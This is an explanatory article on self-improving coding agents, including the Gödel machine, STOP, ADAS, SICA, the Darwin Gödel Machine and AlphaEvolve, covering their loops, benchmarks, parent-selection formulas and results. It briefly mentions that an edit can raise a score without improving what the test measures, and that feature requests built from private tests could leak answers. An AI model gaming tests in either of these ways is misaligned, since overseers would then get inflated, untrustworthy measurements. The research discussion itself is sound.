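# Self-improving coding agents: programs that rewrite their own code and keep the changes that score better

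## What is a coding agent that rewrites its own code?

A self-improving coding agent is a program that uses a language model to write software and can change its own source code. It edits itself, an automatic test scores the edited version, and versions that score well become the starting point for more edits. Such agents date from 2023, but the idea of self-improving machines is older. I. J. Good wrote in 1966 of an "intelligence explosion" that might follow once machines could design better machines, and in 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber described a theoretical machine that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the rewrite will be useful.

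The language model in such an agent is a *foundation model*, a large neural network trained in advance on large amounts of text and code that takes in text and produces text. Training sets its weights, the numbers that determine what it writes. By itself, the model can't open a file, run a program or remember the last conversation. The *scaffold*, the program around the model, lets it do these things. In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) write an agent as a pair $(\theta, \Sigma)$, where $\theta$ is the model's weights and $\Sigma$ is the scaffold. They divide the scaffold into prompts (standing instructions to the model), memory, tools and control logic. A tool might run a terminal command or replace a few lines in a file, and control logic might stop the agent after five minutes. A *coding agent* is a model and a scaffold whose tools let the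 model read, write and run code.

Most of a scaffold is ordinary source code in a folder, so self-modification is easy to set up. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system of that name, defines self-improvement as a coding task whose target is the agent's own repository (the folder that holds a project's code). The agent receives this folder and a request to improve it. The model stays *frozen*, meaning that its weights don't change while the program around it does.

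### The loop

All these systems run the same loop. An *improver*, usually a model with some scaffold of its own, proposes an edit to a program. An *evaluator* runs the edited program on a set of tasks and returns a score. The system keeps the edit or drops it, and starts again. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, write the last step as a rule for the agent $A$ at round $t$, where the tilde marks a version still on trial:

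$$A_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \tilde{A}_{t+1} & \text{if the system accepts the candidate} \\ A_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A system that keeps only the changes that score better has one current agent, and a rejected edit leaves that agent unchanged. Many systems also keep versions that score worse. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) gives pseudocode for a common variant with an *archive*, a store of earlier versions. In each round, the system gives the model part of the archive, and the model writes and debugs a new agent. The evaluator scores the new agent, which goes into the archive with its score, good or bad. Selection happens later, when the system picks which earlier versions to build on.

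### Three things a loop can change

What a gain means depends on what the loop edits. Often it edits a program for some outside problem, and the agent that does the editing is the same at the end as it was at the start. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve searches over candidate algorithms in this way, and Zhou and colleagues say that such a search, taken alone, is task solving and no change to the agent. (Some of AlphaEvolve's results may speed up the training of the model it runs on, which blurs the line.)

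A loop can also edit the agent's own scaffold. SICA, the system that Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison describe in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025), could at first change a file only by rewriting the whole file. During its run it wrote itself tools that change just the relevant lines.

The loop can also change the model itself. SWE-RL, one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, uses feedback from coding tasks to update the model's weights. An agent could in principle go further and rewrite the scripts that train its model. Zhang and colleagues mention this possibility but leave it for future work because training a foundation model takes so much computing.

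Scaffold edits are quicker to make and easier to undo than weight updates, as Ren and colleagues point out, but they don't change the model's own abilities. For that reason, *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) says its scaffold-editing system is not full recursive self-improvement. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds that, for all three targets, repeated optimization is recursive only if the gains make the system better at producing the next gains.

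### The Gödel machine: no edit without a proof

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, set a much higher bar for an edit than a good score. (Later authors often cite the 2007 version of the paper.) His machine is a computer with a lifetime $T$ that receives rewards from its surroundings as it goes along. Its goal at any moment is to maximize the reward it can expect over the rest of its life:

$$u(s, Env) = E_{\mu}\left[\sum_{\tau = \text{now}}^{T} r(\tau) \;\middle|\; s, Env\right]$$

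Here $s$ is the complete state of the machine, including its program, $Env$ is the state of the surroundings, and $r(\tau)$ is the reward at time $\tau$. The symbol $E_\mu$ is an average over the ways the surroundings might respond, weighted by probability.

The initial software has a part that deals with the world, perhaps badly, and a part that searches for proofs. To reason about its own machine, the proof searcher needs axioms: how each hardware instruction changes the state, what the surroundings may do, what counts as reward, the text of the initial program, and the utility function $u$ itself. From these it generates pairs, each made up of a replacement program (Schmidhuber's name for it is *switchprog*) and a proof. It carries on until some proof ends in what he calls the target theorem:

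$$u[\text{switch at time } t_1] > u[\text{do not switch at time } t_1]$$

Then the machine runs the replacement program, which may overwrite anything, the proof searcher included.

The right-hand side is the value of not switching, which means continuing the search, so it includes the value of every better rewrite the search might still find. A proof that switching is better must therefore show that it beats continuing to look for those rewrites, so the machine can't settle for a small gain that blocks a larger one. The proof also covers later rewrites, because the expected reward reflects any harm a rewrite would do to the machine's ability to make good rewrites afterwards. The machine can even change its utility function, but only if the change rates better under the present one, which rules out a switch to a bogus function that gives easy rewards.

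This optimality holds relative to the axioms, which must be consistent, and to the resources and search method that the machine starts with. The machine doesn't need exact values. To justify doubling the speed of a subroutine, for example, it may only need to show that the time saved exceeds the trivial time the edit takes. But Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic has true statements that can't be proved within it, so some good rewrites will have no proof. The machine ignores these, along with any rewrite whose proof it can't find within its time and memory.

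### What a test gives up

An agent built on a language model faces another obstacle to proving that an edit will help, beyond time and memory. A plausible edit might add a tool that runs a project's tests. Zhang and colleagues use much the same example, and note that a tool tuned to one setup may confuse the agent in another. A proof in Schmidhuber's sense would have to show from axioms that the agent will do better with the tool than without it over all its future tasks. The hardware axioms can be supplied in principle, since anyone who has the weights can write down each step of the model's arithmetic. But nobody knows how to use those weights to prove what the model will write when it is given a new tool and an unfamiliar repository.

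The axioms about the agent's surroundings are also missing. Schmidhuber responds to concerns about uncertainty by noting that proofs can concern probabilities and expected values, as many in machine learning do. That is true, but someone still has to specify which tasks users may bring and how likely each one is. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such proofs are impossible in practice without restrictive assumptions, so they measure performance instead.

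A measurement covers only the tasks tried, and it is noisy. If an agent solves half of 50 randomly drawn tasks, the standard error is about 7 percentage points ($\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 50} \approx 0.07$), so a new version that beats the old one by 5 points may be no better. Measurement also loses the look-ahead. A score compares two versions as they are now, not the versions they could lead to, so a loop that always keeps the higher scorer can get stuck on a version where every small change lowers the score. Zelikman and colleagues concede that without proof, any attempted improvement may lower performance, and the damaged version then makes the next attempt. The score is also only a proxy for the utility, so an edit can raise it without improving what the test was supposed to measure.

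But a test can accept a good edit that nobody could prove good. Schmidhuber had already used an empirical approach in the 1990s. His success-story algorithm let a learner modify itself and undid the modifications that had not led to faster reward. He considered the Gödel machine much more powerful in theory, but coding agents have returned to the older approach.

### The tests: SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot

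Without proofs, a great deal hangs on the choice of tasks. Two *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks with automatic marking, recur throughout this literature.

SWE-bench takes its tasks from real problem reports in Python projects. The agent receives a repository and the text of a report, for example that a function returns the wrong answer for an empty list. It has to find the cause and edit the code, sometimes in several files. The evaluator then runs tests on the edited repository and counts the task as solved if they pass. Code style and the quality of any explanation don't affect the score. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of tasks that human reviewers judged solvable, though some were later found to have faults.

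Polyglot has tasks in C++, Rust, Python and other languages. The agent mostly writes a solution from scratch in a single file, though it has to read other files to learn what the task requires. The benchmark's developer uses it mainly to evaluate Aider, his own coding agent. Zhang and colleagues chose Polyglot partly because models are less likely to have seen its tasks in training than those of SWE-bench, and partly because human developers had tuned Aider against it for over a year, which makes Aider a baseline for a machine-designed agent. Scores again depend on tests. The public leaderboard reports *pass@2*, where the agent may look at the test results once and try again. Zhang and colleagues report *pass@1*, where the agent never sees the results, so their figures are not comparable with the leaderboard's.

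Percentages on SWE-bench Verified also need careful reading, because running the whole set is expensive and researchers often use only part of it. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists published results from a random subset, a staged subset that gives some agents more tasks than others, and a selection named SWE-Verified-60. The agents in these results also ran on different models. A higher percentage in one paper than in another may therefore come from the tasks or the model rather than from better self-improvement.

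### First attempts: STOP, ADAS and SICA

STOP, from 2023, applies a program that improves programs to itself. Its improver $I$ takes a utility function $u$, a solution $s$ and a language model $L$, and returns a solution that is with luck better: $s' = I(u, s, L)$. The researchers wrote the first version, which simply requests several candidates from the model and returns the one with the highest utility. To score an improver, STOP averages the utility of what it produces over a collection of tasks $D$:

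$$\hat{u}(I) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(u,s)\in D} u\big(I(u,s,L)\big)$$

But $\hat{u}$ is itself a utility function, and an improver is itself a piece of code. So the improver can go into its own input slot:

$$I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat{u},\, I_{t-1},\, L)$$

Zelikman and colleagues tried this on learning parity with noise, where the solver must predict whether a hidden subset of bits contains an odd or even number of ones, using examples that include some wrong labels. With GPT-4 as the model, average performance on fresh instances rose over one to three rounds. They then took one of the better improvers after four rounds and tested it on five other kinds of problem. It beat the original improver on all five, with scores rising from 21.2% to 75.1% on 3-SAT, a standard problem in logic, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on a version of the quadratic assignment problem. With weaker models, average performance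 fell. Only 3 of 25 runs with GPT-3.5 gained at least 3%, and Mixtral, an open model, declined more gradually than GPT-3.5.

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (ADAS; Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) describes a search over whole agents. A "meta agent" running on GPT-4 reads an archive of earlier designs, writes a new agent as a single Python function, and tests it on validation questions. The search ran for 30 rounds in each subject, and the new agents ran on the cheaper GPT-3.5. On questions not used in the search, the best agent it found scored 79.4 out of 100 in reading comprehension, against 65.8 for the best hand-designed agent, and 53.4% against 39.0% in mathematics. On general-knowledge and science questions, the lead was only three or four points, and the confidence intervals overlapped. Hu and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 lacked the knowledge those questions needed, which no scaffold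 can supply.

Their run on a set of visual puzzles also shows why an archive helps. The best agent there refined its answers with a complex feedback mechanism, which combined ideas from rounds 5, 11 and 12 that had not scored especially well when they first appeared. ADAS is not self-improvement, though, because the same meta agent writes every design, and none of the agents it designs is used to design others. Hu and colleagues list that step as future work.

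Robeyns and colleagues took it in April 2025. In SICA the agent that solves the tasks is also the agent that edits the code. Each round takes the best version so far, gives it the archive of earlier results, and instructs it to find and implement an improvement in its own codebase. "Best" here means a weighted sum of the benchmark score $p$ (between 0 and 1), the cost and the time per problem:

$$U = 0.5\,p + 0.25\left(1 - \min\left(1, \tfrac{\text{cost}}{\$10}\right)\right) + 0.25\left(1 - \min\left(1, \tfrac{\text{time}}{300\text{ s}}\right)\right)$$

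The result is halved if the agent runs out of time.

On 50 random tasks from SWE-bench Verified, SICA's score rose from 17% to 53%, using mainly Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The run of fifteen rounds cost about $7,000 in model fees. The score fluctuated, from 38% at round 4 to 27% at round 8, 47% at round 9, 27% at round 13, and then 53% and 51% in the last two rounds. The 53% should be discounted somewhat because it is the highest of sixteen scores from a single run, on tasks that also helped to decide which version to build on. The five-minute limit also lowered the first version's score, and Robeyns and colleagues say that much of the early gain came from faster file editing and lower cost, which matter less in ordinary SWE-bench scores. Even so, a 36-point rise is too large to attribute to noise.

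The loop added little on tasks where the model was already strong. The reasoning model o3-mini alone scored 87% on competition mathematics (AIME 2024) and 79% on graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond). The agent built around it averaged 76% across the two, and further rounds of the loop barely helped. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that crude reasoning aids in the scaffold interrupted the model, which reasoned better without them.

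The first proposals also influenced later ones. If an early version focused on, say, caching open files, its successors tended to propose variations on that idea, and a poor start could worsen the results for the rest of the run.

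## How does the Darwin Gödel Machine change itself?

SICA builds every new version on the best one so far, so a poor early idea can hold back the rest of a run. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) keeps every version that still works and picks the next one to edit at random, favoring agents that score well and agents with few descendants. Zhang and colleagues first described it in May 2025, a month after SICA, and presented it in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The "Darwin" in the name refers to natural selection, in which mutations aren't guaranteed to be useful and the environment then determines which ones persist.

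In each iteration, an outer program draws a parent from the archive. A model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and writes a request for one new feature. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code, which becomes the child, and the evaluator tests the child on coding tasks. If the child can still edit code, it enters the archive with its score. Otherwise the outer program throws it away.

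### The first agent, and what no agent can edit

The archive starts with a single agent, which Zhang and colleagues kept small so that any improvement would be easy to see. It is a Python program that gives a frozen model two tools. One runs terminal commands. The other views, creates and overwrites files, but it only handles whole files, so the agent has to rewrite the entire file to change one line. The prompt gives the location of a repository, a description of the problem and the way to run the project's tests, and the model decides everything else as it goes.

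In the code that Zhang and colleagues released, the agent and the search are separate programs. The agent has a main file, `coding_agent.py`, and folders for its tools and prompts. The search runs from `DGM_outer.py`. An agent can rewrite any of its own files, including the code that calls the model. It can't change how the search chooses parents or what the archive keeps, and the benchmark is also external to the agent.

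An agent could in principle edit the outer program too, since that is also Python code. Zhang and colleagues kept it fixed because of their budget. Testing a new rule for choosing parents requires running a whole search under that rule and seeing what agents it produces. The researchers estimate that evolving the search this way could take exponentially more computing.

### Choosing a parent

Write $\alpha_i$ for the benchmark score of agent $i$, as a fraction between 0 and 1, and $n_i$ for the number of its children that can still edit code. Agents with a perfect score drop out of the draw. Every other agent gets a weight, and its chance of selection is its share of the total:

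$$w_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\lambda(\alpha_i - \alpha_0)}} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + n_i}, \qquad p_i = \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Zhang and colleagues set $\lambda = 10$ and $\alpha_0 = 0.5$. With those values, the first factor is about 0.05 for an agent that solves 20% of its tasks, 0.5 for one that solves 50%, and 0.95 for one that solves 80%. The second factor is a novelty bonus that shrinks with each working child, from 1 with none to 1/2 after the first and 1/3 after the second.

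Suppose the archive contains agent A, which solves 50% of its tasks, and agent B, which solves 30% and has no children. B's weight is $1/(1+e^{2}) \approx 0.12$, and A's weight depends on how many children it has.

| Working children of A | Weight of A | Weight of B | Chance of drawing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 19% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 32% |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.12 | 49% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 54% |
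| 9 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 70% |

So B, the weaker agent, becomes the more likely parent once A has four working children. If B had solved only 20% of its tasks, A would need ten. When B has a working child, its weight halves, and A, with four children, is the more likely parent again.

Every agent always has some chance of being selected, so the search can return to a neglected version late in the run. Broken children are left out of the count of children, so a parent whose edits keep breaking the agent keeps its full novelty bonus, and the search may keep spending money on it. The SWE-bench experiment drew two parents at a time and the Polyglot experiment drew four, both with replacement, so the same agent could be drawn more than once at a time.

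### From a failed task to a feature request

In the experiments, a separate model analyzed the parent agent's logs and proposed the next feature, although in the short description of the method the parent does this itself. Zhang and colleagues used o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, because they found it reasoned better than the other models available at the time. They add that an agent could in principle do the analysis itself.

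For SWE-bench, o1 receives the parent's code and the record of one task that the parent failed. The record includes the original problem report, a log of what the parent did, the fix it proposed, the benchmark's private tests and the results of running them. o1 summarizes what the parent tried, lists possible improvements and writes one up as an issue, the kind of report programmers file on GitHub to request a change. The outer program gives the issue to the parent. The parent then has a repository and a problem report, as in a SWE-bench task, except that the repository contains its own code.

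The prompt for o1 also includes a lot of human advice. A new tool should work on any repository, so it shouldn't contain paths from a particular project. The agent's code shouldn't contain open-ended loops, which can leave it stuck. The workflow shouldn't force the model to use a certain tool, because the model already chooses tools well. This advice narrows the search to changes that an experienced developer would consider sensible, so not everything the DGM finds comes from blind variation and selection.

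Showing o1 the private tests is risky because a feature request could reveal the answers. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and edits by hand and saw no sign of this.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with the same first author, is more critical of the diagnosis step. It calls the step a bottleneck because people designed it, no agent can modify it, and every self-improvement has to pass through it. An agent in the DGM can get better at carrying out requests, but it can't improve the procedure that generates them.

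### Writing the change and testing the child

The parent makes its edit in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a faulty program can damage. In both experiments, the parent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), an Anthropic model from October 2024, to edit itself. The same main routine handles benchmark tasks and self-edits, so a change that helps with the tasks can also help with later self-edits. For example, a version that retries after producing an empty answer will also retry after producing an empty edit to itself.

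Testing is the expensive part. Zhang and colleagues estimate that running an agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks costs about $350. At that rate, a 200-task test costs nearly $1,200, and testing 80 new agents this way would cost more than $90,000. They therefore test in stages, giving more tasks to the agents that look promising.

Each child agent first gets 10 tasks, mainly to check whether it can still edit a codebase. In the SWE-bench run, only 41 of the 80 child agents could, and the rest were no use for coding or further self-modification. The next stage adds 50 tasks to give a rough estimate of how good the agent is. On SWE-bench, the strongest agents then get another 140, for a total of 200. The Polyglot search has no third stage.

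The 200 SWE-bench tasks come from only three Python projects. About three-quarters are from Django, a framework for building websites, and the rest are from the documentation tool Sphinx and the astronomy library Astropy. The first 10 are all Django tasks.

In Zhang and colleagues' system, any child agent that can edit code goes into the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

### Results and cost

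Each run produced 80 new agents. On SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) both wrote the edits and solved the benchmark tasks, and the score rose from 20.0% for the first agent to 50.0% for the best one. On Polyglot, Claude still wrote the edits but o3-mini solved the tasks, and the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search. Zhang and colleagues then ran the first and best agents on the full Polyglot benchmark, where the agents scored 14.2% and 30.7%.

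The full-benchmark figure is the better estimate, because the search picked its winner by its score on those 50 tasks, and a score selected that way is usually partly luck. Even so, the agent's score more than doubled on a much larger set of tasks. Zhang and colleagues also ran the whole Polyglot search three times and got a mean of 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the gain didn't depend on one lucky run. They did this check only on Polyglot, the cheaper benchmark, so it is weaker evidence of how much SWE-bench runs would vary.

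In April 2025, the best open-source agent on SWE-bench Verified, among those whose results the benchmark's team had reproduced, was a version of OpenHands. With the same Claude model, it solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks, compared with the DGM's 50%. The DGM had therefore roughly caught up with open-source agents built by human engineers, starting from an agent that could only edit files by overwriting them whole. It was still behind the best closed-source agents. On Polyglot, its best agent scored well above Aider.

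One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, roughly three times as much as SICA's fifteen rounds. Testing on Polyglot cost far less, about $5 for 60 tasks with o3-mini. Zhang and colleagues defend the expense by comparing it with the salaries of the engineers who build competing agents, and they expect models to get cheaper. The better agents also tended to cost more per task, though some expensive agents did worse than cheaper ones. The search used only the score, so unlike SICA it did not favor cheaper agents.

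### The edits behind the best agent

Zhang and colleagues publish the code changes that lead from the first SWE-bench agent to the best one. There are six:

1. The agent checks its own answer before handing it in. If the answer is empty or changes only test files, the agent starts again, up to a limit of three attempts.
2. The file viewer can show a range of lines, where before it could only show the whole file.
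3. A command that replaces a piece of text takes the place of the command that overwrote the whole file.
4. When the conversation grows too long for the model, the agent has the model summarize everything except the last two messages, and then continues.
5. The agent writes up to three candidate fixes, runs the project's existing tests on each, and has a model pick the best.
6. Each new attempt gets to see the earlier candidates and their test results. The agent asks a model to choose only if several candidates tie for the best test score.

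The third edit produced the agent that Zhang and colleagues call node 24, and many later agents descend from it. Its new command, `str_replace`, takes the text to find and the text to replace it with. The tool makes the replacement only if the old text occurs exactly once in the file. Otherwise, it changes nothing and returns an error.

This small change removes a common cause of failure. With the old command, an agent fixing one line of a long file had to reproduce all the other lines correctly, and any mistake could break working code. With `str_replace`, it writes only the part that changes. Requiring an exact match also catches the model's errors about what the file contains, because the edit fails if the text to be replaced isn't there.

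Another agent, node 6, had tried much the same improvement but scored only 23.3%, against 40.5% for node 24. Node 6 kept the old command and added modes for editing by line number or by token (here, any fragment of text), along with a list of actions to perform. The new tool is harder to use. The token mode replaces every occurrence of a fragment, which may include unintended ones. A safety check also rejects any edit that changes the first or last three lines of a file too much, which could block a valid change to the imports at the top.

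Zhang and colleagues use this pair to show how much the implementation of an idea matters. That is plausible, but some of the 17-point gap may come from other differences between the two agents. They evidently took different sets of tests, since 23.3% corresponds to 14 tasks out of 60 and 40.5% to 81 out of 200. Node 6 also modified the original file tool, whereas node 24 modified one that could already show a range of lines.

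The published changes also help show how much the DGM invented. The fifth edit uses a function for choosing between tied candidates and routines for running regression tests, which check that old features still work. The starting code already contained both, though the main routine didn't use them. The agent improved the code by adding the loop that connected them, but people had already supplied most of the parts.

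On Polyglot, the agent wrote more of this machinery itself. The best agent makes up to three attempts, runs the tests after each one, and passes a summary of the results to the next. A later edit made the summary more detailed, with separate code to interpret test output in Python, JavaScript and Rust. Its file tool also gained line ranges, string replacement, and commands to insert text and undo an edit. The two searches produced similar features on different benchmarks, which suggests that the features address general weaknesses of the starting agent. The similarity may also reflect the tendencies of Claude, which wrote the edits in both runs.

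### Why the archive survives a bad edit

On the path to the best SWE-bench agent, the agents created at iterations 4 and 56 scored lower than their parents, but the search still built on them. According to *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an announcement by Sakana AI, where three of the researchers worked, some of these weaker ancestors had features that led to large gains in their descendants.

A loop that accepts only improvements would have rejected both agents, and the best agent's line of descent would have ended at iteration 4. A loop that always continues from the newest version would have accepted them but discarded their parents, so it couldn't have gone back if an edit didn't lead to better agents. An archive keeps the parent and the child, so the search can try both.

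The selection formula favors a new child over its parent even if the child scores slightly worse. A new child has no children, while its parent has at least one, so the parent's novelty bonus is at most half of the child's. Suppose the parent scores 40% and has no other working children. Its weight is $0.27 \times 1/2 \approx 0.13$. A child that scores 35% has a weight of 0.18, so it is more likely to be chosen next. The parent is more likely to be chosen only if the child scores below about 31%.

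Tolerating a lower score makes sense for two reasons. First, an edit that lowers the score may still make a later improvement possible, as when a new tool helps only after another edit teaches the agent to use it. Second, the measured drop may be partly noise, because a test on 60 tasks can't reliably separate two agents that are only a few points apart. The drawback is that the search also spends money on children that really are worse.

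### Does better coding mean better self-modification?

The DGM tests its agents on other people's software and then uses them to edit their own code. Zhang and colleagues assume that a higher benchmark score indicates better coding, and that better coding means a better ability to self-modify. If they are right, a change that raises an agent's score also makes the agent better at improving its own code.

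Several of the six edits fit this assumption. String replacement makes it easier to change one line of code, whether in Django or in the agent itself, and summarizing a long conversation helps with any long task. The assumption is weaker when it comes to deciding what to add. A SWE-bench task supplies a known bug and hidden tests that check whether it is fixed, but adding a useful feature to an agent takes some judgment about what will help on future tasks. In the DGM, much of that judgment comes from o1 and a fixed prompt, so the requests a parent receives may not improve as it gets better at programming.

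On Polyglot, the score is an even weaker indicator of how well the program can modify itself. It measures how well the program works with o3-mini, but the program runs on Claude when it edits itself. An edit that compensates for a weakness of o3-mini could therefore raise the score without improving the next self-modification.

*Hyperagents* accepts that the DGM can get better at improving itself within coding, but argues that this does not hold in other domains. For instance, learning to write better poetry would not teach an agent to edit its own code. The successor system it describes lets an agent also rewrite the procedure for proposing changes. As another solution, Zhang and colleagues had suggested in 2025 letting the set of tasks evolve along with the agents, so that self-improvement no longer depended on a single fixed objective.

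The parent-selection formula rests on the same assumption. It uses an agent's own score and the number of its working children, but not the children's scores. If two agents each solve 50% of their tasks and have three working children, they are equally likely to be selected, even if one agent's children all solve 60% and the other's all solve 20%.

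## How does AlphaEvolve improve programs, and does it improve itself?

AlphaEvolve edits other programs, not its own code, so the programs it improves don't need to become better at editing code. Google DeepMind announced the system in May 2025. A user supplies a program and a way to score it, and Google's Gemini models propose thousands of edits. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes the system and its use on open problems in mathematics and on Google's own software.

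### What the user supplies

The user starts with a complete program that runs, though it can be as crude as a function that returns a constant. Special comments mark the start and end of each block that AlphaEvolve may edit. The code outside these blocks stays fixed and connects the editable parts.

The evaluator is usually a Python function that returns one or more numbers, and higher is always better. In mathematics it can be very short. For example, if the user wants the largest network of points and links with some property, the evaluator runs the candidate program to get a network, checks the property and returns the size. In other applications the evaluator might train a machine-learning model and measure its accuracy. Novikov and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve needs few enough candidates that it can use around 100 hours of computing on each one.

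The work needed to set up a problem for AlphaEvolve varies a lot. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, usually needed no more than a few hours. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, reports that subject experts spent many months refining their goals and scoring. They often discovered a constraint they had left out only when they saw the first results.

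### One round of the search

In each round, AlphaEvolve draws a parent program from a database, plus other programs to serve as inspiration. It puts their code and scores into a prompt, along with instructions and any background the user provides, such as equations or research papers. The user can also supply alternative wordings for parts of the prompt, and the system picks among them at random to make the proposals more varied. The model can also write instructions for its own prompts, and AlphaEvolve evolves these instructions in a separate database.

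Novikov and colleagues illustrate a round with an image classifier. The prompt contains an earlier program that labels 79.6% of images correctly and the current one, which labels 86.2%. The model generates two edits, along with a comment that the network is too small. One edit expands the network from three blocks to six, and the other changes the training rule to discourage large weights.

Each edit has a search part, which must exactly match a segment of the current code, and a replace part, which takes that segment's place. For very short programs, the user can have the model rewrite the whole block instead. The DGM's best agents ended up using much the same search-and-replace method to edit files.

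AlphaEvolve uses two models to generate changes to a program. Gemini 2.0 Flash is fast, so the search can try more ideas, while Gemini 2.0 Pro is slower but occasionally produces a much better one.

Like the DGM, AlphaEvolve tests new programs in stages and gives harder cases to the candidates that do well. Novikov and colleagues call this an evaluation cascade. A language model can also grade qualities that are hard to define in code, such as simplicity.

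The user can have programs scored on several measures at once. Novikov and colleagues find that this often helps even when the user cares about only one measure. They suspect that programs that excel on different measures tend to work differently, so the prompts contain a wider range of examples.

### Islands and MAP-Elites

If the database always supplied the highest-scoring program, every prompt would soon contain slight variations on it. AlphaEvolve combines two older methods to prevent this. Novikov and colleagues name the methods but don't give their exact rules, so the details here describe the general techniques.

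The island model splits the programs into separate populations, called islands. The system creates new programs from those on the same island and occasionally copies good programs from one island to another. This prevents a mediocre idea that takes over one island from immediately taking over the rest, and gives a different approach time to develop before it has to compete.

MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, sorts programs into cells and keeps only the highest scorer in each cell. Each cell covers a range of values for features that the designer chooses. These features describe a program without measuring its quality. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as examples.

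Suppose one cell is for programs under 50 lines and another is for programs of 50 to 200 lines. A 30-line program that scores 0.80 and a 150-line program that scores 0.85 are both kept. A new 40-line program that scores 0.82 replaces the 30-line one, even though the 150-line program scores higher. A new 120-line program that scores 0.84 isn't kept, even though it beats every short program, because the 150-line program in its own cell scores higher.

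MAP-Elites discards far more than the DGM's archive does. This suits AlphaEvolve, which generates thousands of programs, while a DGM run produced only 80 agents.

### What changed since FunSearch

Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) already combined proposals from a language model with automatic scoring and islands. It found new solutions to the cap set problem, a question in combinatorics, and better rules for packing items into bins. Novikov and colleagues list the main differences:

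| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code it evolves | one function, up to 10–20 lines | a whole file, up to hundreds of lines |
| Language | Python | any |
| Evaluation | at most 20 minutes on one processor | hours, in parallel, on specialized chips |
| Model outputs needed | millions | thousands |
| Models | small, with no benefit from larger ones | benefits from the strongest models |
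| Prompt | earlier solutions only | also background and feedback |
| Scores | one | one or more |

Several of these changes depend on each other. A stronger model uses more compute per proposal but needs fewer proposals, which leaves more compute for testing each one.

Novikov and colleagues removed parts of AlphaEvolve one at a time to see which ones mattered, and every removal made the results worse. On a matrix multiplication task, they tested the system without evolution, without background in the prompt, without the evolved prompt instructions, with only a small model, and with only one function open to editing. They repeated the first two tests on the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one.

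In the version without evolution, the model started from the original program every time. The comparison shows that building on earlier results works better than repeatedly asking the model to improve the same program. The evidence is fairly limited, with three runs per setting and results shown only as curves. Novikov and colleagues also didn't test the database on its own, so they don't show whether islands and MAP-Elites do better than a simple list of the top programs.

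### Multiplying 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications

The best-known result concerns matrix multiplication. The textbook method for two 2×2 matrices uses eight multiplications, but in 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven, using more additions. The extra additions matter less for large matrices, which can be treated as 2×2 matrices whose entries are blocks, because adding blocks takes much less computation than multiplying them.

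Strassen's method multiplies sums of entries and lets the unwanted terms cancel. Four of his seven products are:

$$\begin{aligned} m_1 &= (a_{11}+a_{22})(b_{11}+b_{22}), & m_4 &= a_{22}(b_{21}-b_{11}), \\ m_5 &= (a_{11}+a_{12})\,b_{22}, & m_7 &= (a_{12}-a_{22})(b_{21}+b_{22}) \end{aligned}$$

Expanding $m_1 + m_4 - m_5 + m_7$ gives $a_{11}b_{11} + a_{12}b_{21}$, the top-left entry of the answer. The other entries reuse some of the same products. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so using the method on the blocks, and again for each block multiplication, takes $7 \times 7 = 49$ multiplications, compared with 64 for the textbook method.

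Any method of this kind with $R$ multiplications comes down to a list of coefficients $u$, $v$ and $w$. Each product multiplies a weighted sum of entries of $A$ by a weighted sum of entries of $B$, and each entry of the answer $C$ is a weighted sum of the products:

$$m_r = \Big(\sum_{i,j} u^{(r)}_{ij} a_{ij}\Big)\Big(\sum_{k,l} v^{(r)}_{kl} b_{kl}\Big), \qquad c_{pq} = \sum_{r=1}^{R} w^{(r)}_{pq}\, m_r$$

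The method works for all matrices exactly when every unwanted term cancels and every wanted term appears once:

$$\sum_{r=1}^{R} u^{(r)}_{ij}\, v^{(r)}_{kl}\, w^{(r)}_{pq} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } j=k,\ i=p,\ l=q \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For 4×4 matrices there are $16^3 = 4096$ of these equations. With $R = 48$, there are 2,304 coefficients to find.

AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searches for the coefficients, rather than evolving the coefficients directly. The first version was a standard program that starts from random numbers and adjusts them step by step to reduce the error in the equations. The evaluator ran each new version from many random starts on several matrix sizes, and scored it on the lowest $R$ it reached and how often it got there. The program that reached $R = 48$ came after 15 mutations. Among other changes, it used different starting values, added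 random noise to help exploration, and included a penalty that pushes coefficients toward whole or half numbers.

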